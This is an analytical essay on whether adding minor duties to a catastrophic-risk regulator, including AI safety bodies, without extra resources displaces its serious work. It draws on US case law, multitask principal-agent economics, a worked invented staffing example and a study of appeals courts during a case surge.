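# How a regulator's mandate and resources affect its work on catastrophic risks

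## The claim, the terms and what would count as a test

Some regulators exist mainly to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a reactor meltdown, an offshore well blowout or the failure of a banking system. In recent years several governments have set up bodies with a similar purpose for the most capable AI systems. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) observe in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that most government agencies concerned with catastrophes have many other roles. The question is whether those other roles detract from the main one of preventing catastrophes.

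The claim is that when legislators widen a regulator's jurisdiction to cover minor harms but leave its staff and budget unchanged, its work on serious cases gets worse. A regulator whose budget grew in step with its tasks therefore can't be used to test the claim, whatever happened to its work afterwards.

A serious case is one in which the potential harm is very large, even if it is unlikely. In a minor case the potential harm is small, though it matters to the people affected, and many such cases can add up. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that the 400,000 or so American deaths a year from smoking would not count as a catastrophe, because they are the sum of many isolated risks, whereas 400,000 deaths in one natural disaster would. So a regulator that works mostly on minor cases may prevent a good deal of harm. The claim concerns only what happens to the serious cases, and someone could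 accept it and still think the work on minor cases justifies the effect on serious ones.

### The terms

Some of the terms come from law, because whether new minor work crowds out serious work depends a good deal on what the law allows a regulator to leave undone.

- A mandate is the set of tasks, powers and duties that the law gives a regulator. The mandate of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, includes approving new drugs and keeping unapproved ones out of the country.
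- Jurisdiction is the range of firms, products and harms over which a regulator has legal authority. The FDA has asserted jurisdiction over drugs that manufacturers sell for putting animals to sleep, while in the early 1980s its Commissioner thought its jurisdiction over the use of drugs in executions unclear.
- A duty to act is a legal obligation to handle every case of a given kind, whatever its importance. When a union member files a complaint about a union election, US law provides that the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" it.
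- Enforcement discretion is a regulator's legal freedom to choose which cases to pursue. The European Commission has indicated that, in enforcing the EU's AI Act, it will focus on whether the companies that signed a voluntary code of practice keep to it, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.
- Reactive work is work that begins with a complaint, an application or an incident, such as an investigation of a pipeline that has ruptured.
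- Proactive work consists of inspections, evaluations and investigations that the regulator starts on its own plan, such as a field inspection of a pipeline that has given no trouble.

Displacement, finally, is a fall in one kind of work because staff time has gone to another. An imbalance between two kinds of work is not enough to show it. Kolt (2024), writing on the law of AI, noted that far fewer resources had gone to large-scale harms, such as risks to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, than to well-documented ones, such as racial bias in tools that predict reoffending. That may well have been so, but work on the documented harms did not necessarily draw staff away from work on the larger ones, which may never have had any.

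### What the law lets a regulator leave undone

The leading American authority on enforcement discretion is the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the FDA to put warnings on the drugs' labels, seize the prisons' stocks and recommend prosecutions. The drugs were approved for medical uses but not for executions. The Commissioner refused. He wrote that even if the FDA clearly had jurisdiction, it could decline to use it, and that in this area it generally acted only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud.

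The prisoners sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the agency. US courts can review most agency action, except matters "committed to agency discretion by law". The Court held that a decision not to enforce presumptively falls within this exception. Part of its reasoning was that no agency can pursue every technical violation. Before acting against one, an agency has to judge whether its resources are better spent on another, whether it is likely to win, whether the action fits its wider policy, and whether it has enough resources to act at all. The Court thought agencies far better placed than judges to set these priorities. It added that an agency that declines to act usually does not coerce anyone, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict.

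Justice Marshall agreed with the result but attacked the presumption as contrary to the rule of law, and he would have let courts review such refusals. Yet he too would have deferred to an agency that explained that other problems were more pressing, so the justices did not really disagree about the need to ration.

The presumption does not hold when a statute specifies what the agency must pursue. Congress may set priorities or otherwise limit an agency's power to choose among cases, and the Court cited the statute requiring the Labor Secretary to investigate union elections as an example. It left open whether courts could also intervene when an agency's policy of non-enforcement is so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its responsibilities.

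A later case about the same agency and much the same facts shows how much an agency's discretion can depend on the wording of a statute. After the last American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental stopped production in 2009, several states imported it from a British wholesaler for use in executions. The FDA announced that it would use its discretion to let the shipments through. But the statute on imports says that the agency "shall request" samples of drugs from unregistered factories and that a drug which appears to be unapproved "shall be refused admission". In *Cook v. Food & Drug Administration* (2013), the D.C. Circuit read those words as commands that left the agency no room for an exception, "no matter how sensible making a particular exception might be". Four years later the FDA (2017) told the Texas prison authorities that a court order still obliged it to turn such shipments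 away.

This distinction is central to the claim about catastrophic risk. If legislators add a minor jurisdiction and leave the regulator its discretion, it can in principle ignore most of the new cases, but it cannot if they add a duty to act, as EU data protection law does for complaints. *Heckler* concerns only what American courts will review, and an agency with full discretion may still drift towards minor cases. Lenz, Gómez Díaz and Thomann, in *Inequality effects of bureaucracies' coping with overload*, describe overburdened bureaucracies as prioritising cases that are easy, quick and salient. *Triage Bureaucracy*, a book on agencies whose tasks outgrow their means, reports that German state ministries and offices with environmental duties still manage most of their obligations and typically put off whatever is non-mandatory or long-term. Preventive work against rare disasters tends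 to be both non-mandatory and long-term. However, the German findings concern environmental and social administration, where the postponed work was not necessarily the most serious.

### Why neglect of a rare harm stays hidden

In most fields of regulation, neglect eventually shows up in the statistics. If a city stops inspecting restaurants, cases of food poisoning should rise within months. A regulator of catastrophic risks gets no such signal, because in most years no catastrophe happens whether it does its job or not. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a committee of the US National Academies at the request of the federal pipeline regulator, acknowledges that the effectiveness of safety rules in these industries is inherently hard to assess, and that trends in incident reports may be no guide when the main concern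 is a catastrophe.

When disasters are rare, even a neglectful regulator will usually have a clean record. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year with careful supervision and 2 per cent with neglect. The chance of a decade without a disaster is then about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰) with careful supervision and about 82 per cent (0.98¹⁰) with neglect.

Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review drug trials, gives a rule of thumb that if no adverse event occurs among n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. (The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the probability at which a record with no events would be only 5 per cent likely. The solution is roughly 3/n.) If we treat years as patients, which assumes that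 the risk is constant and the years independent, forty years without a catastrophe are compatible with an annual risk as high as 7.5 per cent. The oldest government bodies for AI safety are about three years old. The approximation is inaccurate for so few years, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent, so three years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that the risk is low.

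The regulator also cannot count on outsiders to notice catastrophic risks. Sparrow (2009), in *Lessons from the financial 'accident'*, argues that public support for regulation swings between extremes. People blame regulatory failure just after a disaster, then complain that regulation is suffocating the nation when none has happened in recent memory. He adds that risks which seldom materialise and are technically complex attract little public debate, so even the regulators may not discuss them much. A steady stream of minor complaints gets attention more easily because there is a person behind each one.

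The rate of frequent, small harms is a poor gauge of the risk of a rare, large one. BP made the mistake of relying on it at its American refineries before the 2005 explosion at Texas City. CBS News reported that an expert panel led by James Baker, the former secretary of state, found that BP had reduced personal injury rates and mistaken the improvement for a sign that its process safety, meaning the control of fires, explosions and toxic releases, was acceptable. A regulator that judged itself by injury counts could make the same mistake.

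Some minor cases can still help a regulator prevent disasters. Sparrow thinks that in a mature industry, where investigators have already dealt with the obvious causes of accidents, further progress depends on studying precursors, the early events that might have led to a disaster but did not. Some minor cases will be precursors, and a regulator with a narrow remit might never see them. This is probably the best reason to doubt the claim in its general form, but its strength depends on whether the small harms share causes with the large one. At BP's refineries, the personal injuries evidently did not share enough of those causes.

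### Two directions of displacement

People often confuse the finding that minor duties displace a regulator's serious work, which the claim predicts, with the finding that serious duties displace its ordinary work. Suppose legislators tell a food inspectorate to handle complaints about misleading labels, and its inspectors then make fewer visits to plants where an outbreak could kill hundreds. Now suppose legislators instead tell the inspectorate to prepare for deliberate poisoning of the food supply, and it lets the labelling complaints pile up. Both cases show that staff time is limited and that new tasks take time from old ones, but only the first supports the claim.

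The inspectorate that prepared for poisoning could even be evidence against the claim. It gave up its less important work, as a sensible manager would, and it might protect its serious cases again if the next new duty were trivial. But ministers are usually watching when a grave new duty arrives, and prevention that has gone on quietly for years lacks that protection. The inspectorate's response to a grave duty therefore doesn't show how an agency would respond to a trivial one without some argument about why the inspectorate chose as it did.

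In 2021, after years of growing tasks and a shrinking budget, England's Environment Agency decided to ignore pollution incidents with low or no impact and concentrate on the riskier ones. On paper, this is the reverse of what the claim predicts. But officers objected that they usually could not tell how serious an incident was without going to look, and the public had less reason to report incidents that nobody would attend. If they were right, the agency may have missed some serious cases by dropping the minor ones. Finding out which kind of work displaced the other therefore requires looking at the serious work itself, not just the stated priorities.

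### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with a regulator that became responsible for additional minor harms on a known date, while its resources stayed constant or were at least recorded. Comparing a broad agency with a narrow one at a single moment is a weaker test, because legislators may give broad remits to agencies that already differed from narrow ones.

A test also needs a comparison group, because serious work can fall for other reasons, such as a government-wide hiring freeze or a shrinking industry. Suppose a regulator has 24 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the work of one full-time employee) on serious cases, and the number falls to 18 after its remit widens. Over the same period, a similar regulator with an unchanged remit goes from 24 to 20. The fall of 6 then overstates the effect of the wider remit, and the better estimate is 6 − 4 = 2 FTEs. This estimate holds only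 if staffing on serious cases would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both regulators, which is doubtful if legislators widened the remit in response to a scandal at the first one.

The share of posts assigned to serious cases can fall without any displacement. If the regulator gained 20 funded posts for minor cases and kept all 24 on serious ones, that share would drop from 60 to 40 per cent. Counts of inspections can hide displacement, because an agency short of time can keep the count steady and make each inspection shallower. Hours on serious cases, the number of proactive inspections and some measure of their depth are much harder to misread when taken together.

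Ideally a test would also measure harm, because some of the lost hours may have achieved little, and losing them need not increase danger. This is mostly impossible for catastrophes themselves, for the arithmetic reasons given above. The nearest substitute is to count precursors that plausibly share causes with the disaster. If a study finds a fall in serious work but doesn't measure harm, it supports the claim as stated, which is about the regulator's work, but doesn't show how much safety declined, if at all.

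### What each kind of evidence can establish

Hardly any study meets this whole standard. An economist can use a formal model to work out the conditions under which an agency would rationally neglect serious cases, but not how often real agencies meet those conditions. Experiments, and natural experiments in which an outside event changes conditions for some units and not others, are the best way to establish cause. But they mostly concern people such as police officers, judges or inspectors with ordinary caseloads, so applying the findings to catastrophic risk is an inference.

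Comparing many agencies can show whether those with several missions tend to do worse. But such comparisons are poor at separating the effect of the missions from that of other differences between the agencies, and an agency's low score does not necessarily mean that splitting it would help. Carrigan, who has made the most thorough comparison of this kind, concludes that combining missions is sometimes better than separating them.

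Inquiries after disasters give by far the most detail about what officials did with their time, but they begin from a known failure. Carrigan and Cary Coglianese argue that critics and lawmakers typically turn to regulation first after a national disaster (their work is summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*). Viscusi and Zeckhauser note how easy it is to pick out unheeded warnings in hindsight. No one holds an inquiry into an overstretched regulator whose industry has not had a disaster. An inquiry can therefore show how a broad mandate contributed to one disaster, but not that broad mandates make disasters more likely.

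Workload records, such as those from authorities that must handle every complaint, show how staff spent their time and whether backlogs grew. Unless the records sort cases by the harm at stake, a reader cannot tell whether the delayed or neglected work concerned serious harm.

The records of the bodies that oversee advanced AI are the most relevant to current policy, but they are short. Statutes, budgets and headcounts can show whether a body meets the claim's conditions of having many minor duties and few staff. They can seldom show the effect of those conditions, because most of these bodies have no earlier period with a narrower remit to compare against. Their publications are often statements of intent. The European Commission's statement on its code of practice, for example, includes no figure for the staff hours that serious cases will receive.

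## Why small cases could displace serious ones: the theory

Economists have a standard explanation of why even diligent, honest people with several duties neglect some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) sets it out for a principal who delegates work to an agent but cannot measure everything the agent does. The paper begins with schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and drop what the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A legislature has much the same difficulty with a regulator, as does the regulator's head with the staff.

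### The multitask model

Suppose the agent has two tasks and puts effort t₁ into the first and t₂ into the second. The principal can measure only the first. In a regulator, the first might be answering complaints and the second looking for faults that could cause a disaster. The principal sees

x = t₁ + e

where e is a random error with variance s², and pays a wage of

w = ax + b

where b is a fixed salary and a is the reward for each unit of measured performance. Effort has a private cost to the agent, C(t₁, t₂), and the agent dislikes uncertain pay to a degree r. The job is then worth

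at₁ + b − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ra²s²

to the agent, which is the expected wage minus the cost of effort and a deduction for risk.

The agent adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a little more effort on the first and second tasks, that means

C₁ = a and C₂ = 0

The second equation has a zero because nobody rewards the second task. The agent may still work at it, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume people enjoy work up to a limit and need a reward only to go beyond it.

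When the principal raises a, the effect on the second task depends on C₁₂, the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and the agent cuts t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ for every unit added to t₁, where C₂₂ is the rate at which further effort on the second task becomes more costly.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the agent's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂), where the last term represents the pleasure of working. The agent then chooses effort so that t₁ + ½t₂ − 6 = a and t₂ + ½t₁ − 6 = 0, where a is the reward for the measured task. Without a reward, the agent puts 4 units of effort into each task. With a reward of 3 for the measured task alone, effort on that task doubles to 8 and effort on the unmeasured one halves to 2.

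A principal who foresees this will choose a smaller reward. If B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, the best reward is

a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rs²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the gain from more measured effort minus the loss from the unmeasured effort it displaces. The denominator lowers the reward further when the agent is averse to risk or the measurement is noisy. In the invented example, C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½, so the principal should offer no reward once effort on the unmeasured task is worth twice as much at the margin as effort on the measured one.

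Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, which they illustrate with a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and without that attention the job is worth nothing. If the contractor cares only about the total amount of work, not how it is divided between the two tasks, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. Any bonus would lead the contractor to focus entirely on the deadline. With a fixed sum, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the owner asks.

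Most officials already receive a fixed salary, so on this theory they should be willing to put serious cases first if their superiors ask. But a duty to act can reintroduce a reward for measurable work. A complainant can point to a missed deadline and a minister can ask about a backlog, while hardly anyone will protest about an inspection the regulator never planned. The comparison with the contractor is imperfect, because a regulator that neglected disasters entirely would still do some good by answering complaints, and firms have their own safety staff. The case against rewarding minor work is therefore weaker than in the remodelling example, though such rewards would draw staff towards that work in the same way.

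### From workers to agencies

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the model to American federal agencies. He predicts that they will systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if the regulated industry has no influence over an agency and the agency's officials want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress cannot be sure what the officials want and has to judge them by what it can see.

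Biber acknowledges that the theory comes from private firms, where employers can adjust pay much more finely than government can. Civil service rules restrict bonuses and dismissals. Congress has to rely on unpleasant hearings and changes to an agency's budget or jurisdiction, while the President can block its rules or remove its political appointees. Using any of these tools takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save. Because these incentives are so blunt, the model's equations are probably a poor guide to how much effort will shift, but the shift should still be in the direction they predict.

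One of his examples, from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, is the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The Bureau long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, to the detriment of its work on drug distribution and other organised crime, because robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute and carried less risk of scandal and corruption. This is close to what the claim about catastrophic risk predicts, although kidnappings are not minor cases.

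His main case study, the US Forest Service, is harder to apply. Congress created the Service around 1900 to protect watersheds and produce timber. Laws of 1960 and 1976 added or strengthened goals such as wildlife, recreation and scenery, yet timber production continued to rise through the late 1970s and 1980s. In a 1990 survey, the Service's employees described it as heavily focused on timber. It was also slow to gather information on the spotted owl, a bird that depends on the old forests the Service was logging. The Service favored its old duty to produce timber over its newer ones, and a regulator with a long-established mission to prevent disasters might similarly neglect a new minor duty.

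But timber was both the older goal and the easier one to measure, so the Forest Service example cannot show whether habit or ease of measurement mattered more. In a regulator of catastrophic risks, habit would favour the serious work, while ease of measurement would favour the minor work. A new regulator doesn't have much habit yet. Biber also notes that congressional committees and President Reagan pressed for more timber, so the agency's own incentives don't fully explain its choices.

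Biber thinks agencies often can't solve this problem by finding better measures of their neglected goals, because the measures are too expensive or do not exist. One researcher in the 1980s estimated that tracking a single major bird species in one national forest could cost more than a million dollars a year. Measurement is even harder for a regulator of rare disasters, which usually has no events to count.

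Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, look at officials' careers instead of bonuses. In their model, officials have a reason to work hard if good results improve their reputation and prospects. Having several missions weakens that incentive, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is actually pursuing. For instance, if an official runs both a complaints desk and a team of safety evaluators, and the evaluators have a poor year, a future employer can't easily tell whether the official managed them badly or chose to favour complaints.

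A broad mandate might therefore reduce officials' total effort as well as shift it between tasks. Dewatripont and colleagues find that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives and that a professional identity can give an agency a sense of mission. The second finding may matter more for rare disasters. Even under a narrow mandate, outsiders can't judge officials by results when nearly every year is quiet, but fellow engineers can judge whether an evaluation was thorough.

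The way agencies organise their work may also favour minor cases. In *The Character of Harms*, Sparrow (2008) treats catastrophic harms as one of five special categories, which include invisible harms and harms with conscious opponents behind them. His general advice to regulators is to pick important problems and fix them. But after more than fifteen years of working with regulatory executives, he considers it extraordinarily difficult for agencies to organise around a chosen part of a risk instead of their usual functions and high-volume processes. Many can do it once, as a special project, but have no place for it in their routine work.

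Answering complaints is a high-volume process of this kind. A complaint arrives already defined, with somebody waiting for an answer, whereas someone has to define the problem before staff can work on a disaster that has not happened. Sparrow finds that successful projects deal with something larger than a single incident but smaller than a whole class of harm, and that their staff take time to study its structure before acting. Answering a queue of complaints tends to use up that time.

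Managers who are free to set aside the queue of minor cases may still choose not to. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016) argue that, when the same number of lives is at stake, people usually take more care over predictable losses than over low-probability events. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, likewise thinks that policymakers pay too little attention to disasters whose probability is very low or unknown. If they are right, managers will tend to favour minor cases even when no statute or target pushes them to.

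### A worked example

Even without any of these incentives, small cases can displace serious ones because staff run out of time. The regulator in the following example and all its figures are invented.

The regulator's 40 staff each work 1,600 hours a year, for a total of 64,000 hours. Its main job is to evaluate AI models for dangerous faults. It does 20 evaluations a year at 2,000 hours each, which uses 40,000 hours. It keeps the other 24,000 for urgent investigations and for following up on findings from the evaluations.

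Legislators now require the regulator to answer every complaint about any AI product, without giving it more money. It receives 3,000 complaints a year, and each takes 10 hours, for a total of 30,000 hours. That leaves 34,000 hours, which is enough for 17 evaluations with no reserve. Restoring the earlier position would take 19 more staff at 1,600 hours each (30,000 ÷ 1,600 = 18.75).

If the law instead lets the regulator choose which complaints to pursue, it might spend an hour reading each one and nine more hours on each of the most worrying tenth. That takes 3,000 + 2,700 = 5,700 hours, which leaves enough time for all 20 evaluations.

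| Invented case | Staff | Hours on complaints | Evaluations | Hours in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complaints work | 40 | 0 | 20 | 24,000 |
| Duty to answer every complaint | 40 | 30,000 | 17 | 0 |
| Same duty, with more staff | 59 | 30,000 | 20 | 24,400 |
| Freedom to choose among complaints | 40 | 5,700 | 20 | 18,300 |

The duty cuts the hours available for serious work by 47 per cent, but the number of evaluations falls by only 15 per cent, from 20 to 17. Counting evaluations alone therefore understates the loss, most of which comes out of the reserve, which rarely appears in an annual report. If there were 2,400 complaints instead of 3,000, the duty would use up the whole reserve without reducing the number of evaluations.

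The regulator needs the reserve when an evaluation finds a serious fault. Suppose one in five does, and following up each fault takes 4,000 hours. Each evaluation then needs an average of 2,000 + 800 = 2,800 hours, including follow-up. Before the complaints arrived, the regulator could do its 20 evaluations, follow up every fault and still have 8,000 hours to spare. Afterwards, its 34,000 hours are enough for only 12 evaluations with follow-up. It could still do 17 if it didn't follow up the faults, but that would defeat the purpose of looking for them.

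For simplicity, the example treats staff as interchangeable. In practice, someone who handles consumer complaints may not know how to test whether a model could help with biological weapons. If the regulator already employed complaints handlers with time to spare, it would take fewer hours away from evaluations than in the example. If it had to replace evaluators with complaints handlers to stay within its budget, the loss would be as large as in the example and harder to reverse.

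### Keeping an agency to one mission

If minor duties take this much effort away from serious cases, legislators might prefer not to give them to the agency at all. Part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper supports that idea. It considers an employer who finds it easier to forbid an outside activity, such as personal telephone calls, than to limit it. The harder it is to measure and reward the main job, the more activities the employer should forbid. These are not necessarily the least valuable activities, because the employer may have to forbid a valuable one that takes too much of the employee's attention. By analogy, answering complaints could be well worth doing and still be a poor task to give a regulator of disasters. The analogy is imperfect, however, because the outside activities in the model benefit only the employee.

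Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that a principal with two employees should give one all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other all those that are hardest. The principal can then reward the first for measured results without drawing the second away from work that is hard to measure. This suggests that a regulator could put complaints in a separate office. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that they assume tasks can be separated freely, whereas a worker paid by the piece can always trade care for speed. An evaluator whose superiors count evaluations can do the same, even in an office that handles no complaints.

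Creating a separate office also doesn't add any staff hours. If the invented regulator moves 19 of its 40 staff to complaints, the remaining 21 have 33,600 hours, enough for 16 evaluations with 1,600 hours left over. That is one evaluation fewer than before the split. A separate office can keep a rise in complaints from taking more time away from evaluations, but only if someone other than the evaluation staff is responsible for the overflow.

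*Beyond Agency Core Mission* (Lee, 2016) offers the most systematic criticism of narrow missions. It examines the "core mission model", the view that each agency should concentrate on a narrowly defined mission, which often covers only some of its legal duties. This view is popular with scholars and officials, though statutes rarely name a core mission. Lee cites a 2014 newspaper column that blamed the American response to Ebola partly on the many jobs that the Centers for Disease Control had taken on besides controlling disease.

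Lee accepts that a narrow mission makes it easier for an agency to mobilise its staff, build expertise and avoid balancing conflicting aims. All else equal, he expects an agency to do better on aims within its core mission. But somebody has to keep the agency to that mission, and he finds substantial drawbacks whether the agency or Congress does it.

If an agency itself gives priority to some of the duties Congress has assigned it, the rest go unattended. Lee calls the results regulatory gaps and thinks they can lead to crises or controversies. One reason is that an agency's idea of its core mission tends not to change over time, even when the problems do. This counts against narrowing a regulator's mission to guard against catastrophic risk. A regulator that concentrates on the disaster its founders had in mind may overlook one they did not foresee, and the first signs of that disaster may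 appear in the areas it neglects.

If Congress gives each agency a narrow set of tasks, the agencies have to coordinate and may duplicate work. Markets overlap, so the same firm may answer to several regulators, each with its own experts on the same product. Lee argues that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of specialisation, and that a large agency with well-designed internal divisions may then be better. He considers tools such as visible performance measures, deadlines, partly autonomous units within the large agency and pressure from other agencies.

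His argument concerns the total cost of regulation to government and society. Even if he is right, a broad agency may still do less about the gravest risks, because the money saved by not duplicating offices does not necessarily go to the work that the minor duties displaced. But his point about gaps applies directly to serious cases, and it is the point that supporters of narrow mandates most need to answer.

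### What minor cases can reveal

So far we have treated the two kinds of work as substitutes, but the multitask model also allows for complements. If work on complaints makes it easier to look for serious faults, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding work on complaints also increases effort on serious faults. If we change the sign of the ½t₁t₂ term in the earlier invented cost function and replace the 6 with a 2, the agent again starts with 4 units on each task. A reward of 3 still raises measured effort to 8, but unmeasured effort now rises from 4 to 6.

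In this model, the complementarity has to be in the work itself, so that handling complaints makes the serious work easier for the staff who do it. It isn't enough that the public values a regulator more when it does both jobs. This complementarity is plausible when the two tasks need the same skills or files. An inspector who deals with a firm's small breaches learns how its managers behave and which of its records to distrust, and may then need less time to prepare a major inspection.

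Some minor cases are also precursors of disaster. Sparrow describes a Dutch project on trains that illegally pass red signals. Such a breach had preceded nearly every derailment and collision analysed, so the authorities, railway companies and others worked together to reduce these breaches. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that failing to learn from precursors in high-hazard industries "borders on neglect".

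However, the Dutch authorities chose red signals after studying past accidents, not by answering every passenger's complaint. The project is therefore good evidence for letting a regulator look into small breaches, but much weaker evidence for requiring it to handle all of them. A regulator also cannot assume that the useful cases will reach it. At a National Academies workshop on accident precursors, Tjerk van der Schaaf of the Eindhoven University of Technology described blind spots in reporting systems that leave many kinds of near miss unreported.

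The invented regulator spent 30,000 hours on 3,000 complaints, which was enough time for 15 evaluations. If one evaluation in five finds a serious fault, those 15 would have found three. The complaints would therefore have been as useful as the evaluations if three of them, or one in 1,000, revealed an equally serious fault that the regulator would otherwise have missed. This seems a low bar, since the other 999 in every 1,000 could be about minor problems such as wrong invoices and rude chatbots.

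Several things could change the break-even rate. If the reserve would otherwise have gone unused, the complaints displace only three evaluations, which would have found 0.6 faults on average, and the rate falls to one complaint in 5,000. It also falls if the regulator has already evaluated the most dangerous models and the next evaluations would find less. But it rises if complaints reveal faults only after people have been hurt. If a fault found at that stage is worth half as much as one found beforehand, the break-even rate is one complaint in 500.

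The type of harm probably matters more than any of these adjustments. A defect that injures a few people before it injures many will produce complaints, but an AI model that can help someone make a pathogen may not, because someone who wants that help has no reason to complain about getting it. For such harms the rate could be close to zero, and then even a large number of complaints would not make up for the lost evaluations.

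The other argument for minor work is that legislators may give a regulator more money when they see it help thousands of their constituents, whereas a regulator that prevents rare disasters has little to show them. In the example, if handling complaints wins the regulator 25 more staff, it gains 40,000 hours. Complaints take 30,000 of those, which leaves 10,000, enough for five evaluations. But if legislators allow the new money to be spent only on complaints, it won't increase the number of evaluations.

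Prevention may not need this kind of help as much as it once did. ANZSOG's *How regulators can benefit from a focus on risk* (2019) reports Sparrow's view that the public now seems to expect government to do more to anticipate harms. If so, a regulator could make the case for its serious work directly. But voters can expect government to foresee disasters without giving anything up, and that expectation may not last until the next budget.

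### The assumptions that decide the result

The first is the fixed budget. If the new duty comes with enough money, as in the case with 59 staff, it doesn't have to displace other work, though measurable work may still draw attention away from the rest. Partial funding reduces the displacement. With ten more staff, the invented regulator would have 80,000 hours, enough for all the complaints and all 20 evaluations, but its reserve would be 10,000 hours instead of 24,000. Legislators could then point to a larger workforce and an unchanged number of evaluations, even though the regulator would be less able to deal with an emergency.

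The law's demands also matter, and a legal duty can still leave the regulator some discretion. A statute may require an answer to every complaint without saying how thorough it must be. If two hours per complaint are enough, the 3,000 complaints take 6,000 hours, and the regulator can still complete its 20 evaluations and keep 18,000 hours in reserve. If courts then rule that brief answers are unlawful, the complaints can again take 30,000 hours, even though the regulator's jurisdiction has not changed.

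How much the minor cases reveal is the hardest of the three to know in advance, and it depends partly on the regulator's discretion. The regulator that reads every complaint but pursues only a tenth spends 5,700 hours. In that time it could have done just under three evaluations, which would have found about 0.6 serious faults. If its staff pick the right tenth, it finds as many through complaints when about one in 5,300 reveals such a fault, compared with one in 1,000 under the full duty. A broad jurisdiction is therefore much easier to justify when the regulator can choose which complaints to pursue. But its staff must be able to recognise a revealing complaint after an hour's reading, and officers at England's Environment Agency doubted that they could do the equivalent with pollution reports.

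## Experiments and sudden changes in enforcers' workloads

The invented regulator lost almost half its hours for serious work to compulsory complaints, but only because the example assumed that staff would answer the complaints and let other work go. The ideal way to test whether real officials do this would be to give a minor duty to some regulators, chosen at random, and not to the rest, but nobody seems to have run that experiment. Researchers have, however, studied what happened when the workload or staffing of courts, police forces and bank supervisors changed suddenly for reasons that had little to do with their performance.

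Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, the calculation from the earlier example of two regulators, only one of which had its remit widened.

### A flood of compulsory cases

The most direct evidence that compulsory work displaces other work comes from the US courts of appeals, which review trial judges' decisions. These courts must act on every appeal, even if only to dismiss it as late. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) studied two of them after a huge number of immigration cases arrived unexpectedly.

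In February 2002, a few months after the September 11 attacks, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, an agency inside the Justice Department. The Board began to let single members uphold most deportation orders without giving reasons. Its output doubled, and a larger share of the people it ruled against appealed to the courts. Roughly three-quarters of the cases in this surge had begun in places covered by two courts of appeals: the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Their caseloads rose by more than 40 per cent. Congress had not created a new appellate judgeship since 1990, and the judiciary's staffing budget hardly grew during the surge.

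Huang studied the outcomes of civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, copyright or civil rights, rather than those of the immigration cases. Civil appeals come from the trial courts, which the immigration cases bypass, so the surge could hardly have affected them except by adding to the appeals courts' workload. He measured how often an appeals court reversed at least part of the trial judge's ruling or sent the case back.

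From 1999 to 2001, about 10 per cent of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and about 13 per cent in the Ninth succeeded at least in part. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, crowding had lowered the rate by about four percentage points in each court. On that estimate, about 40 of every 1,000 civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit failed that would have succeeded at least in part before the surge. The rate stayed roughly flat in the other circuits.

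The pattern remains when Huang leaves out people who appealed without a lawyer, and also when he leaves out cases involving the federal government, whose own lawyers may have been busy with immigration. The number of civil appeals didn't jump in either court, so a sudden influx of weak cases is an unlikely explanation. Reversals in the two courts had been rising before the surge, and Huang cautiously assumes that the rise would have stopped even without the surge. Assuming that it would have continued would have made the estimated effect larger.

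An earlier shortage of judges at the Second Circuit provided a second test. By the spring of 1998, five of the court's 13 seats were vacant because the Senate would not confirm new judges. Reversals fell as the vacancies accumulated, then rebounded after the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. Politics is a poor explanation because most of the departing judges were Republican appointees and President Clinton chose all the new ones, so the court moved in the same political direction both times.

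Huang can't say exactly how crowding changed the outcomes, but judges may have saved time by letting rulings stand. Ruggero Aldisert, an appeals judge, warned that busy courts may do this because a reversal requires a researched opinion. A regulator's staff face a similar temptation, since accepting a firm's safety report takes less time than rejecting it and defending the rejection. If they give in to it, an overloaded regulator might complete as many reviews as before but find fewer faults.

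Hardly anyone outside the courts seems to have noticed the change. Judges kept citing the same legal standards, and potential appellants did not react in large numbers. Judge Richard Posner had suspected in 1996 that heavy caseloads were leading appeals courts to correct fewer errors. Ten years later, he wrote that he had no impression that quality had fallen. He sat on the Seventh Circuit, which the surge barely affected, but he knew the federal courts well.

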